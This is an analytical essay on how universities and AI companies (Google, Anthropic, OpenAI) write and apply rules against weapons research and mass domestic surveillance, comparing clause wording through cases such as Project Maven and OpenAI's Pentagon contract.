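The main argument for openness is that secrecy harms the university itself. The MIT committee argued that secret research would "inevitably create two separate classes of individuals on campus", according to MIT News, because some students would be unable to enter certain laboratories, often because of their nationality. Secrecy also makes bad science harder to catch, since fewer people can check it. For a related reason, Stanford does not count scholarly work toward promotion unless the whole advisory board can examine it.

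Openness also benefits the public. When a university must disclose its sponsors and results, students and journalists can see what work it does for the military and object to it. This would help the German campaigners who complain about confidential contracts.

These rules don't keep research out of weapons. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, for example, designed guidance for both the Polaris missile and the Apollo moon missions. The missile work was secret, while the Apollo work was unclassified because NASA insisted on it, even though it drew heavily on technology developed for the military. An openness rule would have refused Polaris and allowed Apollo. Many people would like that outcome, but the rule would have refused Polaris because it was secret, not because it was a weapon, and would have allowed it if the Navy had been willing to publish.

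Publication can even make the military problem worse. If a university publishes a better way to tell tanks from trucks in satellite pictures, both the US and Russian armies can use it, whereas a secret method would have gone to only one of them at first. Someone who mainly worries about dangerous techniques spreading might therefore prefer secret research.

In practice, the openness rule excludes much weapons engineering, because armed forces rarely let anyone publish the details of a new missile. It also excludes secret work that few people would object to. To address this, the MIT committee proposed that the provost could open specialized facilities for short, restricted emergency work, such as analyzing biological samples after an attack. An openness rule makes sense as a way to protect an open campus, but it is poorly suited to keeping a university from contributing to war.

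### Review by committee at TU Darmstadt

The Technical University of Darmstadt has a civil clause and reviews projects case by case. Its ethics committee, better known for checking experiments on people, also assesses whether projects comply with the clause.

TU Darmstadt's *Mission* page asks researchers to go through a checklist when they plan a project. If they have doubts, they can drop the idea or ask the ethics committee for a vote. Under the committee's 2015 statute, *Satzung der Technischen Universität Darmstadt für die Bildung einer Ethikkommission*, an internal funding commission or the university executive board member responsible for research can also open a formal case, but a doctoral student with concerns cannot.

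The committee has ten members: five professors, two other employees, two students and a lawyer qualified to serve as a judge. The executive board proposes the members and the Senate confirms them. The committee meets in private and takes no instructions.

TU Darmstadt's *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist* (2014) explains the eight questions. The first five deal with the research: whether it is purely basic, whether its aims are peaceful, whether its purposes are exclusively civilian, whether any military purpose goes beyond protection, supply, reconnaissance or immediate defense, and whether the team has designed the project toward peaceful uses. The other three ask whether the client belongs to the defense sector, whether the university might become dependent on its money, and whether military secrecy could delay publication. The university treats the need for military secrecy as a clear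 sign that the work has gone beyond dual use.

The notes suggest designing dual-use projects to have less military value. A team could make a lightweight rescue robot that can't be armored, or portable solar panels that can't be camouflaged. This helps more than telling engineers to have peaceful intentions. But it works best for a finished machine, because an army that reads the published design can build its own version without the restriction.

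The notes are less clear about targeting. They describe algorithms that help combat drones distinguish fighters from civilians as "problematic", but under a later question they say that an acceptable protective purpose could include distinguishing between combatants and preventing civilian deaths. A researcher working on recognition software could find support in the notes for either approving or rejecting the project, so the committee would have to decide whether its use in combat drones or its protection of civilians matters more.

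In civil-clause cases, the committee weighs the arguments in writing and either supports the project or advises against it. The committee must hear the researcher before voting against a project, and the researcher may revise the proposal. The executive board receives a copy, but the statute does not give the committee the power to stop the work. Under the statute, university bodies are to wait for the committee's vote before they approve research on human subjects, but there is no such rule for civil-clause cases.

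The committee reports to the Senate once a year and must describe civil-clause cases separately. TU Darmstadt says these reports give the main points in aggregated form, so outsiders can't judge the committee by its refusals. Refusals would be a poor measure anyway if researchers drop their worst ideas after reading the checklist. The committee is still active, and TU Darmstadt has published its meeting dates for 2027, with roughly one meeting every two months in the first half of the year.

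### Other kinds of review

Many German universities have a separate committee for the ethics of security-relevant research, known as a KEF. These committees grew out of a 2012 dispute over experiments that made viruses more dangerous. In Dreyer's interview *Militärforschung* (2026), Britta Siegmund, who co-chairs the national body that supports the committees, said they count research as worrying only if a third party could directly use the resulting knowledge, products or technologies to cause significant harm to humanity, life, dignity or democracy. She said little research meets such a strict definition.

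A KEF therefore applies a different test from Darmstadt's civil-clause review. It would be concerned about a published recipe for a deadlier virus even if the project had no military connection. It might have no concerns about software that schedules repairs for German fighter jets, though a civil clause could forbid that work. Both systems depend heavily on researchers coming forward. Siegmund said that responsibility lies with the lead scientists and that many of them probably don't know it.

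Provost approval at MIT is another, stronger form of review, because a campus project with secrecy terms cannot go ahead without it. The provost gave no approvals from 1975 to 2002, although that record doesn't show how many people asked or gave up before asking.

In 2019 MIT added a review of projects involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The three senior officials responsible for international activities, research and legal affairs consider issues such as export controls, data security, national security and human rights. The country involved triggers the review, so an open civilian chemistry project can need it while a missile-defense project for the US government does not.

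### Changes in 2025 and 2026

European universities now face these questions more often because there is more defense money to apply for. The European Defence Fund alone has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third of it for research.

Reviewers in Germany now also look at international partnerships, which were not originally part of the national body's job. Siegmund said these partnerships have become a concern since the start of the war in Ukraine and Donald Trump's re-election, because a university needs to know its partners' aims and values.

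*Dual-Use Forschungsförderung* (2025), a page from Darmstadt's PEASEC research group, lists an internal forum for February 2026 on what security-relevant research the university does. The university has had a civil clause since 2012, so the forum suggests that the review process had not given everyone a clear picture of this research. According to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), the political scientist Christopher Daase argued at a conference in Darmstadt in December 2025 that the heated debate over civil clauses misses the real issues in security research.

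Kassel staff asked for a binding ethics commission, which would have been much stronger than Darmstadt's committee because it could stop a project. Zivile Universität Kassel wanted it to include every group at the university and to decide independently of both the leadership and the Senate. But binding decisions would strengthen the objection that a majority is overruling an individual scientist's academic freedom, which may be one reason Darmstadt settled for an advisory committee.

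### Consulting, spin-off companies and affiliated institutes

A professor who cannot do a project on campus can often do it off campus. Many American universities let faculty spend about a day a week on outside consulting. The New Hampshire rule expressly leaves researchers free to seek classified work elsewhere, and Arizona State's policy does not cover off-campus research.

MIT helps its faculty do classified work off campus. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force who chaired the 2002 committee, testified that many MIT professors took part in classified research at Lincoln Laboratory or held security clearances to advise the government. The committee recommended that MIT hold clearances for faculty who needed them and find them secure rooms off campus. It also proposed a closer relationship with Draper, the laboratory MIT had given up about thirty years earlier over its weapons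 work.

Spin-off companies offer another route. A professor can publish a navigation algorithm, found a company to develop it, and have the company adapt it for a missile under a classified contract. The university has then hosted no secret research, and a committee that approved the original project may have had nothing military to review. Darmstadt's checklist addresses part of this problem with a warning about clients that work through intermediaries such as foreign spin-offs. The Kassel staff wanted to extend their civil clause to "transfer", the university's dealings with business, politics and civil society. This could have covered university support for a military start-up, but hardly what its founders did after moving out of the university.

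In Germany, much military research takes place at institutes outside the universities, including several run by the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied-research organization. Fraunhofer directors usually also hold university chairs, so the same person may work under a civil clause at a university and for the defense ministry at a Fraunhofer institute.

Whether these routes are loopholes depends on the purpose of the university's rule. MIT wants an open campus but is glad for its professors to serve the military elsewhere, so Lincoln Laboratory is an intended part of its policy. Its committee mainly worried that outside classified work would take professors away from students without their department heads knowing. A university that opposes weapons research itself has more reason to object, but it usually has less authority over work that professors do on their own time and that someone else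 pays for.

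## Rules that forbid weapons and other kinds of harm

A university or company can accept the armed forces as a customer but have a rule against helping them hurt people. Under such a rule, an army dentist may use a chatbot and a navy may pay for research on ocean currents. Unlike an openness rule, it addresses what many objectors care about most. But researchers and software companies rarely injure anyone themselves. Someone else does it later with what they made, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how closely work must be connected to an injury to be forbidden.

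### The University of Michigan's "kill-maim" clause

During the Vietnam War, students and faculty at the University of Michigan protested against its secret military research. In 1968 the faculty adopted a rule against contracts whose "specific purpose" was to destroy or incapacitate human beings, and a committee began to review classified proposals. When the committee discussed a proposal to the Army's tank command, it noted in its minutes that the results could help detect enemy vehicles but that this was not the mission of the research. One member objected that the project would make weapons more effective. That was probably true, but the rule was easy to satisfy because almost any research on sensors has some specific purpose other than killing.

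In 1972 the Regents, the university's governing board, approved a stricter rule. It barred classified research whose purpose or clearly foreseeable result was to destroy human life or incapacitate people. People on campus called this the "end-use" or "kill-maim" clause. It did not cover unclassified work, so a professor could study the same question for the same Army office if the results were not classified. That limit is odd for a rule about harm, since published research can also be used to kill people. In 1986 the student assembly recommended extending the clause to all sponsored research, without success.

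The Michigan Daily's *Regents to add chapter in long research debate* (1987) describes how the clause worked in practice. Theodore Birdsall, a professor of electrical engineering, had spent more than 30 years running a classified project funded by the Office of Naval Research, and he needed classified access to Navy ships. In 1984 the faculty's Research Policies Committee rejected an extension because the work could be used to kill or maim people. The vice president for research overruled the committee. When Birdsall applied again in 1987, the committee approved the project, but some members voted against it because they saw direct applications to anti-submarine warfare. Birdsall replied that no such application would be possible for at least 40 years.

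The clause had no time limit, so Birdsall's answer did not clearly help. If Birdsall was right, the dissenters were trying to stop research in 1987 because it might lead to the sinking of a submarine in 2027. But the forecast could have been wrong, and Birdsall, the only person in the room who knew the subject well enough to make it, also wanted the funding.

A dispute over publication, not weapons, led to the clause's repeal. In 1985 the committee rejected political scientist Raymond Tanter's classified study of arms control because it did not meet the publication conditions. The Regents heard complaints that this limited academic freedom and asked for a review. Nine of the twelve reviewers wanted to drop the kill-maim clause and require publication within a year of funding ending, with rare exceptions. One of the twelve, the historian David Hollinger, argued that this would leave almost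 no classified research for a kill-maim restriction to cover, according to The Michigan Daily (1986).

The Regents repealed the clause on April 17, 1987, by five votes to two, but they did not adopt the strict publication rule that was supposed to make it unnecessary. Knopper (1987) reported in *Research restrictions relaxed* that the new policy required publication but set no deadline. Under the policy, the purpose of a classified grant had to be "clearly in the public interest", and the university "normally" refused unreasonable limits on publication (Lincoln, 1987). Department heads, deans and the vice president took over from the central review committees. The University of Michigan's *Implementation of the Regents’ Policy on Research Grants, Contracts, and Agreements, FY06* (2007) confirms the date and describes the replacement as a policy on openness.

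Thomas Senior, an engineering professor who welcomed the repeal, called the old clause "difficult to interpret and open to guesswork". The Birdsall case supports his view. But "the public interest" is no easier to interpret, and the physicist Daniel Axelrod complained to Lincoln that the Regents had made a fairly vague policy extremely vague. The practical stakes were small at the time, since in September 1987 the university had only two classified projects, worth less than $500,000 together, in a research budget of $182 million.

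### Project Maven and Google's principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The project used machine learning to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, and later grew into the Maven Smart System. Google worked on the early software, and many of its employees learned of this only in 2018. Thousands signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google answered that its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. The employees feared that the military would use the flagged images to decide whom to strike, which could happen even if Google's description was accurate.

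In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within days Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ...". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, as well as technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

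The words "or implementation" let a reviewer consider what a system does as well as what its makers say it is for. "Principal" and "directly" narrow the rule by exempting systems that injure people only as a secondary function or indirectly. Google never had to decide publicly whether the rule forbade Maven itself.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications. Rules about harm are hard to apply to cloud contracts because the supplier rents out computers and the military decides afterwards what to run on them.

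Google removed the whole list of forbidden applications on February 4, 2025. Its principles now commit it to develop AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2018 principles already required Google to weigh benefits against risks for technologies with a material risk of harm, but they ruled out weapons whatever the benefits, whereas Google can now weigh the benefits and risks of weapons as it does for other technologies.

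Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, attributed the change to global competition over AI. They wrote that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. This is a respectable argument for selling to democratic armies, and it may justify some weapons, since a democracy under attack needs them. But it doesn't explain why Google couldn't have written a narrower exception. Under the old text, an employee could argue that a project conflicted with a specific sentence. Under the new text, managers judge the overall benefit, which gives the employee much less to argue with, particularly when those managers also want the contract.

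### The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's policy of June 2024 listed weapons under a heading about "illegal or highly regulated weapons or goods", together with drug dealing and human trafficking. It forbade users to design, make, alter, market or distribute weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems "designed to cause harm ...". Its drafters seem to have had gun traffickers in mind more than arms manufacturers.

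ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records Anthropic's wording as of March 2026 in *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. By then Anthropic had dropped the words about marketing and distributing weapons. It had added bans on designing "weaponization and delivery processes", on evading controls to acquire weapons, and on making high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

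The version that took effect on November 12, 2026 describes defense industry work more specifically. Anthropic now forbids users to "develop or operate software or components for the testing or operation of weapons", and gives targeting, fire control and engagement as examples. Users also may not mount weapons on drones or vehicles. The phrase "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" replaces the old one about systems designed to harm human life, and expressly includes retrofitted hardware. The new phrase covers a device built to destroy an unmanned radar station, which arguably fell outside the old one if nobody called it a weapon.

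Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules, with examples drawn partly from misuse in weapons development that the company had seen over the past year. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge, adds that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to build guidance or control software for weapons. Such software plausibly already broke the old rule, since nobody can design a guided missile without guidance software. But someone who wrote only the tracking code could more easily deny designing a weapon than writing software for targeting. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) tells companies that build on Claude that a client or their own legal department can hold them to a rule once it is explicit.

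According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic also added a paragraph stating that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A missile manufacturer may therefore use Claude for payroll or to draft a lease, but not to improve the missile. This fits a rule about harm better than a ban on the whole industry would, because running payroll doesn't injure anyone. Using Claude for payroll does free the manufacturer's staff for other work, but so do ordinary services such as office cleaning.

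Governments can negotiate different terms with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that position would let the Pentagon do targeting work that Anthropic forbids to an arms start-up with an ordinary account.

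### From an image to a strike

These rules differ mainly in how many steps and other people's decisions they require between the work and the injury. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to recognize vehicles in aerial photographs. An army runs the model on drone video to map trucks and tanks. Another program ranks the vehicles by military value and proposes a weapon for each. An officer approves one of the proposals, and guidance software steers a missile into a truck carrying two people.

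The table shows how each wording applies to the work at each stage for a customer without a special contract. Michigan's clause applies only to classified work.

| Work | Michigan, 1972 | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the recognition model | Depends on how far ahead the committee looks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Running it over an army's drone video | Probably forbidden | Disputed | Probably allowed by the weapons section | Unclear |
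| Ranking the vehicles as targets | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Guiding the missile | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Google's 2025 principles don't set a point in this chain where work becomes forbidden. A reviewer could approve the missile guidance if the expected benefits were large enough, or reject the drone video if the army had a record of bombing civilians.

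Everyone who forbids any stage forbids the last one, and few people would object to training a general recognition model. The disagreement is about the middle stages, where language models and image software are also most useful to an army. For those stages, Anthropic's new text depends on the word "targeting", which the policy doesn't define. US military doctrine uses the word to mean selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to them. By that definition, the program that ranks the trucks does targeting but the program that finds them doesn't, even though the ranking would be impossible without it.

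A customer whose work with the drone video is allowed under Anthropic's weapons section could still break another part of the policy. The section on surveillance forbids tracking people without their consent and lists "battlefield management" as an example, as it did in 2024. Another section forbids helping with any act of violence against people or property. Read literally, that covers every strike. Because the bans overlap, a gap in one is harder to exploit, but honest customers also have more trouble knowing what is allowed.

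### Purpose, foreseeability and directness

A test based on purpose has the advantage of judging people by what they are trying to do. The University of Louisville bars programs whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life or maliciously incapacitate people, and Illinois State University's *Classified Research* policy forbids contracts for research "for the purpose of killing, maiming or incapacitating" through military warfare. Very little research meets Louisville's description. An engineer who designs a bomb to break through concrete can say that its primary purpose is to destroy bunkers, a general can say that its purpose is to deter a war, and both may be sincere. A purpose test may well allow the target list in the chain above on the ground that it is meant to help officers decide faster or avoid hitting the wrong truck.

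A foreseeability test removes that excuse, since good intentions don't make the strike harder to predict. But the test is far too broad. Anyone who publishes a better method for recognizing vehicles can foresee that some army will use it, so a strict reader would forbid the first stage of the chain, along with much traffic research. Michigan's rule included the word "clearly" to try to prevent this. A rule could go further by counting only harmful uses expected within a set period, say ten years, or only those that are more likely than not. Either change would have helped with Birdsall's project, though the committee would still have had to rely on forecasts by the applicant or the Navy.

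Google's phrase "directly facilitate" seems closest to how people ordinarily think about responsibility. Most of us would blame the person who hands over a loaded gun during a fight more than the one who mined the iron. But it is hard to decide what makes help indirect. If it depends on the number of technical steps, a company can add steps by splitting one program into three. If it depends on someone else making a free decision, the target list is indirect help whenever an officer has to approve each strike, even if the officer approves a hundred an hour. A ban on direct help would then cover little besides the weapon itself and software that fires without human approval, which would make it close to a rule about machine autonomy.

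If a rule names forbidden activities, as Anthropic's now does, nobody has to predict an injury or judge how directly the work would lead to one. A request for fire-control code is forbidden whether or not anyone ever fires the weapon. Such a rule is also easier to enforce on accounts that the company can monitor, since the request itself may show what the user is building. But users can leave the forbidden activity out of their requests. Code that keeps a camera centered on a moving object is much the same for a wildlife photographer and for someone fitting explosives to a drone, and the second person has no reason to mention the explosives. The company also has to update its list as practices change, which may be why Anthropic's now includes retrofitted hardware and armed drones.

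### Offense and defense

None of these tests distinguishes the side that starts a war from the side trying to survive it. A Ukrainian crew shooting at an incoming bomber intends to destroy it, foresees that the pilots may die, and uses software that directly helps them do so. Many people would want a rule that permits this but still forbids help with an invasion, and the obvious candidate is to allow only defensive work.

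OpenAI once relied on something like a distinction between offense and defense. It dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. That December, it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that protect against attacking drones, and it presented the work as defensive. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* of July 2026, however, OpenAI rejects a categorical line between offense and defense because people can describe the same capability or operation as either one, strategically or tactically, "depending on its purpose, context, and intended effects".

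Military systems used for defense can also support attacks. Counter-battery radar helps protect a town by tracking incoming shells back to the gun that fired them, which also lets the defender shell the gun's crew. Air defenses protect a country's cities, but they can also protect its airfields while its bombers attack a neighbor. Even an army fighting a defensive war has to attack to retake a village. A supplier that sees only the software can't tell these situations apart, and a ministry that wants the software will call it defensive.

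The argument doesn't rule out every narrower distinction, though. A system that shoots down unmanned drones destroys a machine, whatever strategy it serves, and usually injures nobody. Michigan's clause and Google's 2018 principles could have permitted it because both concerned harm to people, but Anthropic's ban on destructive force does not. For computer security, Anthropic has found a workable substitute for the distinction. Users may look for weaknesses in systems they own or have the owner's permission to test, but may not break into others. Someone can check, at least in principle, whether the owner gave permission. This test wouldn't work for artillery, because armies don't seek permission from the owners of their targets.

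OpenAI replaced the distinction with review of individual cases. It does not bar targeting as such, but it gives closer scrutiny to systems that automate substantial parts of it. Reviewers are to consider a system's role in the process, its "proximity to the use of force", and whether people can effectively manage it. Causal distance is one factor among several, and there is no fixed point at which the company must refuse. A reviewer could approve the program that ranks trucks for one army and reject it for another whose officers approve everything on the screen. That may be more sensible than a fixed rule if reviewers treat similar cases alike. OpenAI compares the process to common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows.

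## Rules against surveillance of a country's own people

Spying on people rarely injures them directly, so rules about weapons and harm mostly don't cover it. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate rules for it. Both will help the US government gather intelligence on foreign countries but refuse to help with mass domestic surveillance, which is roughly a government's large-scale monitoring of people in its own country. The companies, the Pentagon and their critics disagree about exactly what the phrase covers.

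### Why the companies accept foreign intelligence work

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic has also written exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover sabotage campaigns.

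There are good reasons to treat foreign and domestic spying differently. A government can't get a warrant from a neighbor's courts to find out whether that neighbor is preparing an invasion, and the answer may save many lives. At home, it has police and courts that can investigate people they have grounds to suspect. It also has far more power over the people it watches there. A list of everyone at a protest in Chicago is more dangerous in the US government's hands than in the Australian government's, because the US government can arrest the people on it. OpenAI warns in its July 2026 principles that mass domestic surveillance can undermine the institutions and public trust that democratic accountability depends on.

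### What "mass", "domestic" and "surveillance" have to settle

Neither company gives a threshold for "mass" surveillance, and "mass" can refer to the number of people watched or to the lack of any reason to suspect them. Under either meaning, recording every call in Ohio is mass surveillance and tapping one suspected bomber's phone is not. A harder case is an agency reading the messages of all 40 members of a protest group because one of them may have broken a window. The group is small, but the agency has no grounds to suspect 39 of its members.

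"Domestic" can refer to territory or to legal status. US surveillance law gives special protection to "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live. That includes an American retiree in Lisbon but not a German exchange student in Boston. A rule based on territory would protect the student and not the retiree.

"Surveillance" can mean only gathering information, or it can also include analyzing information the government already has. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) writes that the US government has long used the word only for gathering. On that view, an FBI agent who deliberately searches a database for an American's messages isn't conducting surveillance. Few people outside the government would use the word this way, but a contract that doesn't define it leaves room for the government's meaning. Brad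 Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, made the same complaint in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). He doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque's account supports his.

### The laws in OpenAI's contract

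OpenAI's contract for classified work relies heavily on existing law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied it to phone companies' records of where a phone has been. But government agencies buy location records from data brokers, which collect them from phone apps. According to a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cited by The Spokesman-Review, agencies treat the data they buy as "publicly available information" that they can analyze without a warrant. Laperruque wrote in March 2026 that the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning for this and that no independent court had ruled on it.

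The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents, usually with permission from a special court. Its Section 702 has let agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, along with the messages of Americans who write to them. EPIC, a privacy group, says the government claims the right to search the Americans' messages without a warrant too. EPIC also cites a report that Anthropic was willing to let its models analyze Section 702 material, so Anthropic's limit apparently still allows Claude to analyze some information about Americans.

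The government also used FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for about a decade, until Congress banned the practice in 2015. EPIC regards buying data as a way around that ban.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets rules for intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover, much of it abroad. A president can change the order without Congress's approval. Laperruque writes that military and intelligence agencies rely on it when they buy large commercial datasets.

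The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the armed forces from acting as police unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. It is more relevant to soldiers who make arrests than to an analyst who compiles files and never gives them to the police.

### The clauses compared

The surveillance section of Anthropic's usage policy forbids users from tracking even one person, in any country, without that person's consent. The words "mass" and "domestic" do not appear in it. The ban covers location, movements, online activity and associations, and expressly includes "analysis of previously collected data", which the government's narrow meaning of surveillance would leave out. Users also may not build surveillance tools for these purposes or have Claude suggest whom the police should investigate. They may still analyze aggregated or anonymized data, such as how many people use a bridge each morning.

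A rule this strict would stop a lot of ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic narrowed it for the Pentagon to cover only mass surveillance of Americans. This limit is less clear than the fairly precise rule that applies to a private detective using Claude, because it depends on a phrase that Anthropic's public statements explain mainly by example.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the wording the company published on February 28, which allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the laws above. Almost every part of this restriction is weak. Monitoring is arguably not "unconstrained" if any rule limits it, even one that only requires analysts to delete their files after five years. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities"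 can be read as limiting the ban to what the law already forbids. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that "private information" would have left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

After an outcry, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new language, which OpenAI published on March 2. The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends this to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use" of commercial personal data. The new language is an improvement because it drops "unconstrained", names purchased data, and mentions use as well as purchase. "Nationals" adds a small group of people who are not automatically citizens, such as those born in American Samoa.

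The new weakness is that the wording requires intent. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". Agencies that collect data on foreigners often collect data on Americans too, and they call this incidental even when they know it will happen. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were American, the military received the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

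OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services under this contract. Laperruque called that restriction meaningful but asked whether an intelligence agency could have another Pentagon office run its searches. Carson doubted that the contract contained the exclusion, because such a rule would keep the models out of urgent analysis for the war with Iran. Outsiders would need the full contract to check.

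OpenAI first defined domestic surveillance in its July 2026 principles. It opposes domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". It also opposes using AI to fabricate evidence, to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them. Surveillance is domestic if a government directs it at "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction", which includes a German student in Boston. The definition makes no exception for accidental surveillance, and it covers analysis even if the government doesn't consider analysis to be surveillance.

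The definition is less clear about what "mass" means. It seems to cover retaliation against a single journalist, which is sensible but stretches the word. The word "unconstrained" also reappears, with the same problem as in February. These principles are for choosing and reviewing partnerships, and OpenAI hasn't said it rewrote the Pentagon contract to match them.

### An example with purchased location data

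Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records covering a million residents of Phoenix. The records contain no names, but it is easy to identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one dental practice. The office adds browsing records from a second broker, then has a language model write a profile of each resident that lists their home, workplace, church, doctor and any protests they attended.

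Before language models, an agency could buy such records but would have needed a huge number of analysts to read them all, so in practice it looked up only a few people. Now that language models can do the reading, the agency can profile everyone.

Under the government's reading of the law, the office needs no warrant. It would also have a precedent, since the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept. A court might still require a warrant if it extended the 2018 ruling on phone records to purchased data, but few residents would know they had grounds to sue. The table shows how each text would apply to the profiles.

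| Text | Whom it protects | Does it forbid the profiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, for a customer without a special contract | Anyone | Yes, even a single profile |
| Anthropic's stated limit for the Pentagon | Americans | Yes, as Amodei explains the limit |
| OpenAI's contract, February 28 | U.S. persons | Probably not |
| OpenAI's contract, March 2 | U.S. persons and nationals | Yes, if the office meant to track them |
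| OpenAI's principles, July 2026 | Everyone in the government's jurisdiction | Probably, unless approval and limits on use are enough |

The office would have trouble calling this accidental, because it chose an American city. The March clause would be much less certain to apply if the office had bought a worldwide dataset to look for foreign agents and the model had profiled everyone in it. The July definition would still cover the Americans in the dataset, but the office could say that a senior official had authorized the search and limited who could read the results. OpenAI's reviewers would have to decide whether those limits were enough.

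The March clause also doesn't cover some foreign nationals in Phoenix. The office could in theory ask for profiles of only those on temporary visas or without papers, but it would probably have to examine everyone's data to find them, which might itself break the clause.

### Whether the law already settles the matter

Amodei argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. His example was also purchased data. Each record may be harmless, but a model can combine them into a full picture of someone's life, automatically and for a whole population. A person interviewed for *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said that the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analyzing it. Amodei's point about the law is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because lawmakers who allowed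 agencies to buy data were not deciding whether to allow a file on every resident.

The Pentagon replied that it had no such plans. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Emil Michael, the undersecretary who handled the talks, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing surveillance law but would not let suppliers set its rules.

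If mass domestic surveillance is illegal and nobody plans it, a clause against it should barely restrict the Pentagon. A senior administration official raised a better objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that the term has a large gray area and that the Pentagon can't negotiate individual uses with a supplier. An analyst with an urgent question shouldn't have to wait while a software company's lawyers decide whether monitoring 300 people counts as mass surveillance. But that is a reason to write a clearer clause, and the March language on purchased data shows that the Pentagon could accept one.

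The Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but its agencies have bought Americans' location data and consider that legal. It evidently doesn't count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance, while Amodei thinks they qualify, at least once a model analyzes the data at scale. The law can't settle this disagreement because none of the laws in OpenAI's contract defines "mass domestic surveillance." *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) describes court-released emails in which Amodei told Michael that US law does permit domestic surveillance.

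Even people at OpenAI misjudged what the law allows. Katrina Mulligan, its national security chief, wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to get or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept cited the 2022 intelligence report and called this false, at least by the Pentagon's own account. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the original contract left open some new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

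The Pentagon may still be right that some of this surveillance is already illegal. Dorf's *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* argues that mass surveillance may violate the Fourth Amendment, but that Anthropic had sound reasons to want an explicit exclusion. One reason is that a contract term applies from the first day, while a lawsuit over a secret program can take years to begin. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties groups, urged a federal appeals court to consider how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

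If a contract merely cites the law, a change in the law could also weaken the contract's limits. OpenAI says its agreement refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so a later loosening would not apply. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) found nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. The clause published in February gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for Executive Order 12333 or the Pentagon's directives on intelligence.

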